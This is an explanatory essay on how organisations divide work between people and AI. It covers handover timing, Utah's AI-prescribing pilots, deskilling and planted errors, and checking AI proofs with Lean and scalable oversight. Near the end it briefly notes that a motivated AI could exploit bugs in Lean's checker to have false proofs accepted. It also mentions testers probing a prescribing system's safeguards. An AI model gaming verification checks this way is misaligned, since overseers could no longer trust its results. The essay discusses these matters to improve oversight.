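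Suppose the data scientist can find the data in 20 minutes. The AI succeeds 90% of the time, but checking its data takes 25 minutes and each failure means trying again, so using it takes about 28 minutes of the data scientist's time on average. If this were the only step, the data scientist should do it. Now suppose the AI will do the analysis and the draft anyway, also with a 90% chance of success, and checking the draft takes 30 minutes. If the data scientist finds the data first, the whole job takes about 53 minutes of their time. If the AI does all three steps, its chance of success falls to 81%, but the job takes only about 37 minutes because the data scientist checks just once, at the end. The AI should therefore find the data, even though the data scientist is better at that step.

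This calculation assumes that the final check reveals earlier mistakes. A polished report can hide that the AI used the wrong data, and in medicine or engineering such an error may matter far more than 16 minutes. An organisation may then want a person at the earlier step despite the extra time. However, combining people and machines does not always help. In Zanardelli's simulations (*Navigating the safe harbor paradox in human-machine systems*, 2025), combinations that did not improve the work enough to cover their costs could do worse than either people or machines alone.

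Dependence between steps also limits how far an organisation can keep people away from the machine's outputs, as Zerilli and colleagues suggest. A border officer can search a bag without knowing what the passport gate found. But a doctor choosing a treatment needs to know the AI's diagnosis and how certain it is, because a risky operation may be right at 95% certainty and wrong at 60%. The hospital can still tell the doctor not to redo the diagnosis, but some patients' symptoms will plainly not fit it, so the hospital needs a way to send those cases back.

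## Changing the division over time

A hospital that sends unusual scans to its radiologists and leaves the rest to its AI will eventually want to change this split. The software may improve or develop a fault, the radiologists may gain or lose practice, and each month's results add evidence about which scans are better left to the AI. Dynamic allocation is a division of tasks that changes in response to these developments.

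The division of tasks can change on two time scales. Within a task, control can pass from machine to person (handover) and back (handback) in seconds or minutes, as when a driver brakes to switch off cruise control and later switches it on again. Handover differs from deferral because the person takes over a job already under way instead of receiving a new case. Over months, an organisation can widen a system's authority as good results accumulate, or take some of it away.

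### Who starts a handover

With cruise control, the driver starts the handover. A partly automated car may signal the driver to take over when it meets conditions it cannot handle. Adaptive automation changes the division of tasks in response to measured changes, such as a rise in the person's workload or a fall in their performance.

Deciding when to switch a task between person and machine is extra work for the person. Bailey, Scerbo and colleagues (2006), in *Comparison of a Brain-Based Adaptive System and a Manual Adaptable System for Invoking Automation*, gave participants several simulated flight tasks to do at once. In one experiment, the electrical activity of participants' brains determined when a tracking task switched between manual and automatic control. In the other, participants switched it themselves. Those who did their own switching reported a higher workload and knew less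 about what their gauges showed. Employers are unlikely to monitor their staff's brain activity, but they could base automatic switching on the length of a queue or the time spent on each case.

Handing work back to people can also make them better at monitoring automation. In *Effects of Adaptive Task Allocation on Monitoring of Automated Systems*, Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996) had people watch an automated engine display while they did two other tasks by hand. For the first 40 minutes, participants missed most of the automation's failures. Some then ran the engine task themselves for ten minutes. After the automation resumed, they detected significantly more failures than people who had only watched. The improvement was similar whether everyone in a group got the ten minutes of manual work or only those who had been monitoring badly. The experiment followed participants for less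 than an hour after the change, so it does not show how often a worker would need to take over the task over a year.

Drivers have much less time to respond when an automated car hands back control. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, Eriksson and Stanton (2017) asked 26 people in a simulator to resume control at motorway speed when there was no emergency. The drivers took from about 2 to 26 seconds. If designers allow only enough time for the average driver, the slowest will not be ready.

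In *Transition to Manual*, Merat, Jamson and colleagues (2014) found that drivers who took over from automation needed around 35 to 40 seconds to steer steadily again. A car at 70 miles an hour covers about three-quarters of a mile in that time. Drivers did better when the automation switched off at regular intervals than when it switched off because they had been looking away from the road, which gave control to drivers who were not ready for it.

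### Whether handover needs equal partners

Zerilli and colleagues include handover and handback among their design principles, but they think it works only if the person and the machine are nearly equal in skill, with the machine perhaps slightly better. Otherwise, they consider it dangerous. If they are right, the method fails wherever an AI is far better than the experts.

Their own example, cruise control, does not fit the condition well. Cruise control holds a steady speed better than most drivers, but the driver takes over when a child is about to step into the road because cruise control cannot detect the child at all. A handover should depend on who will do better in the situation that prompted it, and average skill is a poor guide to that.

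Equal skill is not enough either, because the person may have lost track of what is going on. Suppose a car drives into heavy rain that its designers did not plan for. Each minute, the car has a 5 in 50,000 chance of crashing, while an alert driver has a 1 in 50,000 chance. But a driver who takes over suddenly has a 10 in 50,000 chance of crashing in the first minute. If the rain lasts one minute, a sudden handover doubles the risk of a crash. If it lasts ten, the total risk is 19 in 50,000 with the handover and 50 in 50,000 without it, so handing over is much safer. With a minute's warning, during which the car keeps driving and the driver watches the road, the total falls to 14 in 50,000. In this example, a sudden handover is safer than leaving the car in control only if the rain lasts longer than about two and a quarter minutes.

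If the AI is better than people in every situation, including those that trigger a request for help, handing control to a person in an emergency only adds risk. Designers should instead give the machine a safe way to stop.

But it can still make sense to give experts some cases for practice, although this adds more errors when the gap in skill is wider. If the AI errs in 1% of cases and experts in 5%, giving experts 500 cases out of 10,000 adds about 20 errors. If experts err in 20%, it adds about 95. An employer can make practice safer by choosing cases in which someone can correct a mistake before it does harm.

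### Utah's prescribing pilots

In October 2026 Nolla Health, a New York company, began a one-year pilot in Utah in which an AI prescribes acne treatments to adults. Patients answer questions and scan their faces with a phone. The AI can prescribe only topical treatments, and a clinician handles anything else, according to KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*. Nolla says this is the first US pilot in which a state regulator has authorised AI to issue initial prescriptions.

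Utah had already let another company, Doctronic, use AI to renew existing prescriptions for 191 common drugs. That pilot began in January under terms set out in the state's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026). The acne stages below follow Nolla's description in ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026).

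| | Acne prescriptions (Nolla) | Renewals (Doctronic) |
|---|---|---|
| Review before the prescription is issued | First 100 patients, by two physicians independently | First 250 patients |
| Review of every case afterwards | Up to 500 patients, at least weekly | Next 1,000 patients |
| Review of a sample | 10% a month, plus every escalation or side effect | 5–10% a month |
| Conditions for moving on | 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events, the state's written approval | Measures such as agreement with physicians, but no pass marks |

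Nolla's AI can gain authority in two ways. Physicians check every decision beforehand at first, then every decision afterwards, and then only a sample. The company may also ask the state to let the AI make more kinds of decisions. Its chief medical adviser, Zaid Fadul, told KSL that he hoped to extend the acne service to patients as young as 13 and that the company was exploring birth control. Good results in treating adults' acne would be weak evidence for either expansion.

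The stages resemble the training of doctors, who also work under close supervision before they work alone. *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (Perrone, 2026) cites experts who say they do not oppose AI prescribing but want it to meet standards as rigorous as those for human doctors. The comparison has limits, because an AI that handles 100 ordinary cases well may not know when something is badly wrong, as a young doctor with the same record probably would.

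### What a clean record can establish

If a system's true error rate is *p* and its cases are independent, the chance of seeing no errors in *n* cases is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for *p* gives about 3/*n*, the highest error rate still reasonably compatible with an error-free record. This shortcut is known as the rule of three.

The rule assumes that the reviewers notice every error. If they catch only a share *c* of them, the limit rises to about 3/(*cn*).

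| Cases with no error found | Highest plausible error rate if reviewers catch every error | If they catch half |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 6% |
| 250 | 1.2% | 2.4% |
| 500 | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| 1,250 | 0.24% | 0.48% |

A clean first stage in the acne pilot would therefore rule out a system that often prescribes the wrong treatment, but not one that does so for one patient in 40. That would justify moving to the next stage, in which a physician still looks at every case within about a week and can usually correct a bad skin cream in time, but it would not justify ending review.

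Nolla's target is easier to meet because it allows some disagreement. A system that physicians disagree with 8% of the time in the long run still has an 18% chance of reaching 95% agreement over 100 cases. The second stage, with 500 cases, would detect such a system far more reliably.

The way the state counts disagreements can matter as much as the number of cases. In the renewal pilot's first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the first physician agreed with 91% of those, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. A second physician reviewed the case when the first wanted more information, and at least one of the two approved the renewal 97% of the time. The AI would have missed a 95% target like Nolla's if the state counted only the first physician's decisions, but met it if the state counted approval by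 either physician.

Slides from the State of Utah report that physicians agreed with the AI about as often as they agreed with one another, which is a reason not to take the lower figure too seriously. But the physicians worked for Doctronic, saw the AI's recommendation, and relied on the information it had collected. If the AI failed to ask about a symptom, the physician might have no way of knowing. The state has since begun an independent evaluation.

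Even perfect agreement with physicians would show only that the AI prescribes much as they do. To show that it prescribes better, the state would need to track patient outcomes.

A record also applies only to the version of the system that produced it. Physicians thought that the renewal AI was overly cautious in 31% of the clinical cases it did not approve, and Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more. That may help patients get their medicine. But the old version had sent those cases to a physician, so its record of safe approvals is little evidence that approving them would be safe.

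### Rare and grave errors

Suppose an acne prescription seriously harms one patient in 5,000. A pilot with 500 patients has about a 10% chance of including even one such case, so it will probably record no serious adverse events whether or not the danger exists. Sampling prescriptions after the pilot is also slow to reveal faults. If physicians review 10% of prescriptions and a fault affects one in 1,000, it takes about 30,000 prescriptions to have a 95% chance that the fault appears in the sample.

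Nolla's plan to review every side effect is more useful, because a physician sees any harm that patients report, even if the case isn't in the sample. But it misses harm that nobody connects with the prescription, such as a skin cancer that the patient keeps treating as acne.

Testers can learn more about rare dangers by inventing cases that involve them. If one patient in 1,000 has a condition that makes a treatment dangerous, a 500-patient pilot will probably include none. But if testers gave the AI 300 invented patients with that condition and it handled all of them correctly, its error rate on such patients would probably be below 1%, which would put these errors below one in 100,000 prescriptions. This method depends on the invented patients resembling real ones and on the testers thinking of the condition.

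Fadul says that Nolla tested more than 10,000 cases before the launch. The value of this testing depends on how many cases were dangerous and how the AI handled them, but KSL's report includes neither figure. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reports that outside testers who tried to defeat the renewal system's safeguards found potential vulnerabilities. The office judged that the safeguards still made harm to typical users unlikely.

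Restricting what the AI may do is the best protection against errors no one has foreseen. An AI that can prescribe only skin treatments cannot give anyone a fatal dose of a heart drug, however badly it fails. This limit makes the small acne pilot reasonable. Its 500 cases would be far too few for an AI that prescribed blood thinners, and the renewal pilot's list includes two, apixaban and rivaroxaban.

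### Taking authority back

A staged plan also needs rules for returning to an earlier stage. In April, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board asked the state to suspend the renewal pilot. The Utah Department of Commerce refused in its *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), because a physician was still reviewing every renewal before it went to a pharmacy. That was a good reason at the time, but it will no longer apply once the AI issues renewals before a physician reviews them. The state says it can modify or cancel the pilot if the system misses its safety benchmarks, and the agreement lets either side end it at any time for any reason.

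Officials are more likely to use such a power well if they decide beforehand what will trigger it. Otherwise, a company with many satisfied customers can explain away each bad result. A single grave error should be enough to restore review before issue if the same fault could harm other patients, at least until someone finds the cause. An update, a new group of patients or missing reports should also bring back closer review, because each weakens the evidence for the current stage.

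For ordinary errors, the state needs a threshold that will not be crossed too often by chance. Suppose physicians review 100 prescriptions a month and normally disagree with 5% of them. If full review resumed after any month with ten or more disagreements, it would resume by chance about once every three years. If the true disagreement rate doubled to 10%, full review would resume after about two months on average. A lower threshold would catch the increase sooner but cause more false alarms.

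Some of a system's authority can be withdrawn without switching it off. Utah removed one drug from the list of drugs the system could renew and kept the others, much as California barred Waymo from freeways but not from city streets. Any work taken from the system returns to people, who must still be able to do it.

### Evidence that skills fade

Colonoscopy provides the most direct evidence so far that doctors may get worse at working without AI after they start using it. During the procedure, a doctor looks for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer, and software can mark suspicious spots on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers four Polish centres that introduced such software in late 2021. The centres still did some colonoscopies without it, so the researchers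 could compare unaided procedures from the three months before the software was introduced with those from the three months after.

Before they began using the software, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients. After they began using it, they found one in 22.4% of the 648 patients they examined without it. The difference was 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Each doctor had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

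The study did not randomise doctors to use AI or not, so something other than the use of AI may also have changed. Including the 734 procedures with AI, the centres did 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period, 74% more than in the first, and busier doctors may search less carefully. The doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of the patients they examined with AI, a lower rate than before AI was introduced. The difference could be due to chance, but a helpful tool should raise the rate, so the drop suggests that the patients or the working conditions may have been different.

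Three months also seems a short time for doctors to lose a skill they built over thousands of procedures. They may instead have changed their habits, perhaps by waiting for the software to mark something, and a habit might be easier to reverse. What a hospital should do depends on which of these happened.

Pilots have worked with automation for much longer. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with varying amounts of automation switched off. The pilots' manual control was a little rusty but mostly intact. They had more trouble keeping track of where they were, deciding what to do next and recognising failed instruments, especially if they tended to let their minds wander while the automation flew. This is discouraging for work that consists mostly of judgement, because thinking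 skills seem to fade before manual ones.

Mitchell and colleagues report similar concerns about software developers, who can become so distant from code written by AI agents that even simple problems are hard to fix. They add that careless approval could teach later AI systems that poor work is acceptable, because AI developers often train systems on people's reactions to their output.

People who learn a job with AI may never acquire the skill. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, gave nearly 1,000 Turkish high-school students different kinds of help with mathematics. Students with an ordinary chatbot did 48% better on practice problems than those without one, but 17% worse on a later exam taken without AI. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely avoided the harm. A hospital that trains junior radiologists with AI faces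 the same choice between improving their current work and developing their skill, although reading scans is very different from solving school problems.

### Practice, rotation and planted errors

If a person may have to take over, an employer can keep them ready by having them practise without AI. A simulator can safely produce failures that a worker might not meet in ten years. The pilots' results suggest that the exercises should make people work out what is happening and decide what to do, as well as practise the physical controls. A radiology department could do something similar with old scans whose diagnoses it now knows, and show each radiologist what they had missed.

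Rotation gives people real cases instead, which keeps them familiar with current patients and equipment. It may also improve monitoring, judging by the ten-minute spells in the experiment by Parasuraman and colleagues. If a colleague settles every disagreement between the worker and the AI, the hospital avoids most of the extra errors and the worker gets feedback, but this takes more expert time.

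It is much less clear how much practice is enough. The Polish doctors still did 47% of their colonoscopies without AI in the second period, yet their detection rate fell. Either the fall was not mainly due to a loss of skill, or practice on nearly half of all cases did not prevent that loss. A hospital therefore has to test its doctors without AI from time to time and give more practice to those who are getting worse, rather than rely on a fixed quota of unaided cases.

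Planted errors are instead meant to keep a checker looking. Airports insert images of weapons into X-rays of harmless bags for this reason. In *Low target prevalence is a stubborn source of errors in visual search tasks*, Wolfe, Horowitz and colleagues (2007) found that people searching for rare targets miss many of them mainly because they become less willing to report one, rather than worse at telling targets from harmless objects. Short bursts of practice with many targets and immediate feedback restored their willingness, and the effect carried over to later searches with rare targets.

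Planted errors also lead human checkers to override more correct outputs. Suppose an AI makes 10 errors in 10,000 outputs, and planted errors raise the checker's catch rate from 30% to 60% but also raise the false override rate from 0.1% to 0.5%. The checker now corrects three more real errors and wrongly changes about 40 more correct outputs. At an airport this matters little, because a false alarm only means that someone opens the bag. A hospital could limit the harm in a similar way by sending every objection to a second reader instead of letting the first one change the result.

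Planted errors are at least as valuable for measuring checkers. If a hospital plants 100 errors and its checkers find 60, they probably catch between 50% and 70% of errors of that kind. In the first stage of a pilot like Utah's, the state could plant a few dozen unsuitable prescriptions among the real ones and remove them before they reached a pharmacy. It would then know whether 95% agreement meant that the AI was nearly always right or that the physicians were approving whatever they saw.

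Routine checking is still not a good job. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) asked four small groups of psychologists and computer scientists to check an AI's grading of 82 test answers in 20 minutes, or about 15 seconds an answer. Many tried to check every answer and found it ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to look for the AI's particular weaknesses or make sure that borderline cases were fair. Rotating people through such investigations, as well as through cases they handle without AI, gives them a reason to understand the system they may one day have to take over from.

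## Whether people keep a share of the task as AI improves

Dividing cases between people and an AI reduces errors only while each does better on some of them. In the earlier example of 1,000 cases, experts beat the AI on the 200 unusual ones, so the split made 28 errors while the AI alone made 48. Suppose a new version of the AI errs on 8% of the unusual cases instead of 20%, and nothing else changes. The AI alone would make 24 errors and the split would still make 28, so a hospital that kept the split would be paying experts to decide 200 cases and getting four more errors as a result.

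The hospital may be able to give experts a smaller class of cases. Suppose 10 of the AI's 16 remaining errors on unusual cases come from 40 patients with a certain implant, and experts would make only four errors on those patients. Sending just those 40 cases to experts reduces total errors to 18. But the experts' share falls from 20% of the cases to 4%, and the benefit is easier to lose. If the hospital misses half of the 40 and mistakenly sends experts 5% of the other cases, the split saves about one error instead of six.

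Each new version of the AI could again shrink the class of cases that people handle better. Whether any of these cases remain depends largely on whether people's advantage comes from skill, which the AI may acquire, or from information it cannot get.

### Chess teams

Garry Kasparov, then the world chess champion, lost a match to IBM's computer Deep Blue in 1997. The next year he played Veselin Topalov in León, Spain, and both men used computers during the games. Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 without computers a month earlier, but this match ended 3–3, apparently because the computers cancelled out his advantage in calculation.

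In 2005, an online "freestyle" chess tournament let people and computers team up however they liked. Two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won it with three computers, ahead of grandmasters who also had machines. Kasparov argued in a 2010 essay, *The Chess Master and the Computer*, that how they worked with the computers mattered more than anyone's strength at chess. Many writers took such teams as a model for the future of work.

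Chess programs kept improving, and a person can now add very little to the best of them. In top-level correspondence chess, where players have days for each move and may use computers, nearly every game is a draw. The draws don't measure the human contribution exactly, because two perfect players would probably draw too, but they leave little room for a clever human partner to make a difference.

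Chess is an especially bad case for people because the whole position is on the board, so the player knows nothing that the program doesn't. It shows that people's advantage in skill can disappear within a couple of decades, but it is much weaker evidence about whether a doctor who can examine the patient will keep a share of the task.

### When the AI alone beats the assisted person

Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, model how skill and information interact. In their model, a person estimates an unknown quantity, such as the severity of a disease, from many small clues. The person and the AI each have some of the clues, and a more capable AI uses more of them. Information overlap, written *λ*, is the share of the AI's clues that the person already has. If the AI uses 100 clues and the person has 45 of them, the overlap is 45%.

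A perfect reasoner would account for the shared clues when combining the two estimates. Someone with correlation neglect treats the estimates as independent and counts the shared clues twice, as the radiologists in the chest X-ray experiment did.

Let *h* be the precision of the person's information, *a* the precision of the AI's, and *p* the precision of what anyone would know before seeing the clues. Precision here means one divided by the variance, and it grows in proportion to the number of clues. The expected squared errors are:

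- person alone: 1/(*p* + *h*)
- AI alone: 1/(*p* + *a*)
- person with AI and correlation neglect: 1/*T* + 2*λa*/*T*², where *T* = *p* + *h* + *a*

The term 2*λa*/*T*² is the penalty for overlap. Comparing the last two errors gives the threshold beyond which the AI alone beats the assisted person:

*a* > [*h* − 2*λp* + √((*h* − 2*λp*)² + 8*λh*(*p* + *h*))] / 4*λ*

Suppose the person has 100 clues and prior knowledge is worth another 100. The table shows which arrangement is best as the AI uses more clues.

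| Overlap | Person alone is best | Person with AI is best | AI alone is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low (45%) | Never | Up to 155 clues | Above 155 |
| Intermediate (67%) | Up to 67 clues | 67 to 111 | Above 111 |
| High (85%) | Up to 100 clues | Never | Above 100 |

When the overlap is below half, even a weak AI helps, because it adds more new information than it repeats. At intermediate overlap, a weak AI makes the person perform worse, and the AI helps only once its new information outweighs the double-counting. At high overlap, which in this example starts at 75%, the assisted person is never the best choice, so the organisation should rely on the person alone until the AI outperforms them, and then on the AI alone.

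In all three patterns, the AI alone eventually does better than a person using it. Amin and colleagues call this inevitable as AI improves, but the result depends on the assumption that people never get better at using AI. In the low-overlap case with an AI that uses 160 clues, the AI alone has an error of 0.385, where 1 is the error of a guess made without any clues. The person who double-counts has an error of 0.389, but a person who combined the two estimates perfectly would have an error of 0.368. People who use AI perfectly never do worse than the AI alone, since they can adopt its answer when they have nothing to add.

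That would not guarantee anyone a job. Perfect use lowers the error by about 4% in this example, but the model leaves out the cost of paying the person, which may outweigh the gain for routine decisions.

An organisation could, however, work around correlation neglect without training people out of it. The expert would record an estimate before seeing the AI's, and a program would then combine the two, allowing for the overlap between them. The program would need records of past cases with both estimates and the true answer. Amin and colleagues cite a proof by Peng, Garg and Kleinberg that, without such joint records, no method of combining estimates can be relied on to outperform both the expert and the AI, except under restrictive conditions.

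The AI may also be unable to reach the threshold, because the model allows for clues that an AI cannot get, such as some of what a doctor observes at the bedside. If the AI in the low-overlap case could only ever get 140 clues, it would never reach 155, and the assisted person would stay ahead despite the double-counting. In the model, then, people can keep a share by learning to use the AI better or by knowing things it can't find out. This is still only a model, and a hospital would need to measure its own overlap for the model to be useful there.

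### A test with nine sets of questions

In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) measured how much people add to a model that far outperforms them. They assembled 1,886 questions from nine sources. Some tested expert knowledge, reasoning or fact-finding, others required reading a long text, and others asked whether an AI assistant in a transcript was behaving suspiciously. GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, answered them all, and so did 420 online workers who were not experts in the subjects.

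The researchers excluded one source from the main comparison because the model was right 98.3% of the time on its questions, leaving almost no room for improvement. On test questions from the other eight sources, the model was right 68.9% of the time and the workers' majority answer was right 49.9% of the time. The best way of combining them, which used the workers' answer only when the model was relatively unsure, was right 69.3% of the time. That is about four more correct answers out of 952 than the model alone, far too few to distinguish from chance.

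A perfect router would have gained much more, because the workers were right and the model wrong on 8.9% of the questions. Those questions were hard to identify. On the suspicious-assistant transcripts, the model's confidence did not predict at all whether it was right, even though people tended to detect manipulation that resembled everyday fraud and the model tended to detect technical threats.

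Xu and colleagues also tried two kinds of help on the questions where the model was least confident. One showed workers the model's two most likely answers with explanations. Their individual accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, slightly above the model's 37.7%. But they improved by 17.4 percentage points on questions the model got right and by only 5.3 on those it got wrong, and the smaller gain could be due to chance. They had mostly adopted the model's good answers, as the medical students did, and had not become much better at rejecting its bad ones.

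In the other, the model broke each question into smaller ones and passed those it was unsure of to people. This method seemed to help with looking up facts and with long texts, though the samples were small. It got none of the 17 suspicious-assistant questions right. The model would divide a conversation about gardening into questions about gardening, with none about whether the assistant was acting suspiciously.

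An earlier study by Jain and colleagues, which Xu's team used to plan theirs, found a larger benefit from combining people and AI on factual questions. People were right 80.6% of the time, the AI 87.7% and the combination 89.3%. The combination beat the AI alone by 1.6 points when the gap between people and AI was seven points, compared with 0.4 points in Xu's study, where the gap was 19. The two studies used different questions and models, so this is only weak evidence that the benefit shrinks as the gap widens. Experts would probably have added more than the online workers, especially on the science questions, but a hospital or laboratory today could also use a much stronger model than GPT-5-mini.

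### Comparative advantage

The economic theory of comparative advantage gives a reason to expect people to keep some work even if AI becomes better at everything. David Ricardo argued in 1817 that two countries can both gain from trade even if one produces every good more efficiently. Each should specialise in the goods it can produce while giving up the least production of other goods.

The same reasoning applies within a hospital. Suppose an AI takes one minute to read a scan or write a letter to a patient, while a doctor takes 20 minutes to read a scan and five to write a letter. If the hospital has a single AI that is busy all day, each letter the doctor writes frees a minute for the AI to read another scan. The doctor should therefore write letters, even though the AI writes them faster.

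This works because the AI's time is scarce. In an hour, the doctor writes 12 letters, which frees 12 minutes of AI time. If the hospital can rent more AI time at $5 a minute, the doctor's hour is worth $60, but at one cent a minute it is worth 12 cents. Comparative advantage means the doctor's work has some value, but that value may be far too low to live on.

The example also assumes that the letters are equally good. If the doctor makes one more serious mistake than the AI in every 100 letters, and each mistake does $100 of harm, an hour of the doctor's letters saves 12 cents but does $12 of extra harm. In high-stakes work, being slightly less accurate than the AI can easily make a person not worth employing at any wage.

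Limited supplies of chips and electricity could keep AI expensive to run, and people would then keep more of the work. But a hospital, for example, would be using doctors because it couldn't afford enough AI, and its patients would have little reason to welcome this.

### Information that only people have

A person who is less accurate than an AI can still improve its decisions if the two have different evidence. In an example from Amin and colleagues, a disease affects one person in 1,000, and a doctor and an AI each detect 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy people. A flag from either one, considered alone, means a 6.5% chance that the patient is ill. If both flag the same patient and their evidence is independent, the chance is 83%. A worse doctor, who detected half of the cases and wrongly flagged 2% of healthy people, would still raise the chance from 6.5% to about 64% by agreeing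 with the AI.

How long such an advantage lasts depends on how long the AI lacks the evidence. A new sensor or a fuller medical record can provide some of it, and people can also pass it on. If a nurse notices that a patient seems confused and types this into the record, the AI can use the observation too. A court could likewise record the facts about defendants' mental health and finances that the best bail judges took into account. People would still have a share of the task, but they would supply evidence and the AI would make the decision.

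Some knowledge is harder to hand over to an AI. An experienced nurse may sense that a patient is getting worse without being able to say why. A hospital could ask nurses to rate how worried they are and let the AI learn what the ratings predict. This would work only if it kept employing nurses with enough practice to have such hunches.

People's share of a task is most secure where the decision depends on their own wishes. An AI might predict better than any oncologist how long a treatment will extend someone's life, but the patient has to say whether the extra months are worth the side effects. This gives patients a lasting part in the decision but does little to preserve the oncologist's role. Experts may also keep a role because someone must be accountable for the decision, and they can be accountable without being more accurate than the AI.

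### Checking work that people could not have produced

Experts can sometimes check an answer they could not have found. *A Deterministic Linear Time Algorithm for Minimum Spanning Tree* (Khanna, Putterman and Song, 2026), published on 23 November 2026, gives a method for connecting all the points in a network using the links with the smallest total weight, such as length. The method makes no random choices, and its running time grows only in proportion to the size of the network. Computer scientists had looked for such a method for decades.

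Aaronson (2026) reports in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that three researchers wrote that an AI model, GPT-6.2 Astra, had generated the main ideas of a proof "with minimal human intellectual intervention". Their part was to verify the proof carefully, then simplify and clarify it. Aaronson, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, adds that his wife had spent about two years on the same problem.

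This division of labour, in which the AI supplied the ideas and the experts tidied up, is new. Fourteen months earlier, in September 2025, Aaronson wrote that AI almost certainly couldn't write a whole research paper that was correct and good (quoted in Willison, 2025). He said it could help an expert get unstuck, which he called a "sweet spot".

People are well suited to checking proofs because they can follow a proof one step at a time. Anyone who rejects an AI's proof has to identify the step that fails, so a mistaken rejection is unlikely to last. A radiologist who doubts an AI's reading of a scan usually has no comparable step to point to.

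A program can replace even the human who checks a proof. Lean is a language for writing proofs in enough detail that a computer can verify every step. *Linear Single-Source Shortest Path, Almost* (2026), a paper on finding the shortest routes through a network, also used GPT-6.2 Astra for some of its proofs, and its authors released Lean files for the shortest-path results.

Levent Alpöge obtained a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how prime numbers are distributed, with Anthropic's models. The proof is 17.4 million lines of Lean, far more than a person could check by hand. Reading it at one line a second for 40 hours a week would take more than two years. In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, Aaronson (2026) observes that nobody had yet had to retract an AI result with a Lean certificate, while several results without one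 had been wrong enough to need retraction.

People still have to check that the theorem in the file is the one they meant and that the checking program is sound. Aaronson mentions past bugs in Lean's core that allowed proofs of 0 = 1, and wants remaining weaknesses fixed urgently because a sufficiently motivated AI could exploit them. This system-level oversight uses experts' time well because one repair to the checker protects every proof that depends on it. Mathematicians also want to understand the proof for themselves, which Aaronson expects to take years, but the result's correctness will no longer depend on their understanding it.

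The same method can work for software. Brown University's assignment *Return to Moravia* (2026) has computer science students take their own program for connecting a network and use Claude to translate it into Lean and then prove it correct. According to the course, much more code will come with proofs because AI makes them easy to write. But a proof shows only that a program meets its specification, and a person has to decide what the specification should be. That is fairly easy for a program that must connect every point at the lowest cost, but nobody can write a comparable specification for a good parole decision or a correct diagnosis.

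For work without such proofs, researchers are trying to use AI to help people check AI, an approach called scalable oversight. In one version, debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a person judges between them. Researchers hope that a flaw is easier to recognise once an opponent has pointed it out. Another version breaks a hard question into pieces that a person can judge separately.

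Xu and colleagues note that experimental evidence on these methods is still limited, and that AI overseers may share blind spots with the systems they check. Their gardening example also shows that the AI that divides up the question can leave out what the person needed to check. An organisation that wants to rely on such help can test the assisted person with planted errors, as it would any other checker.
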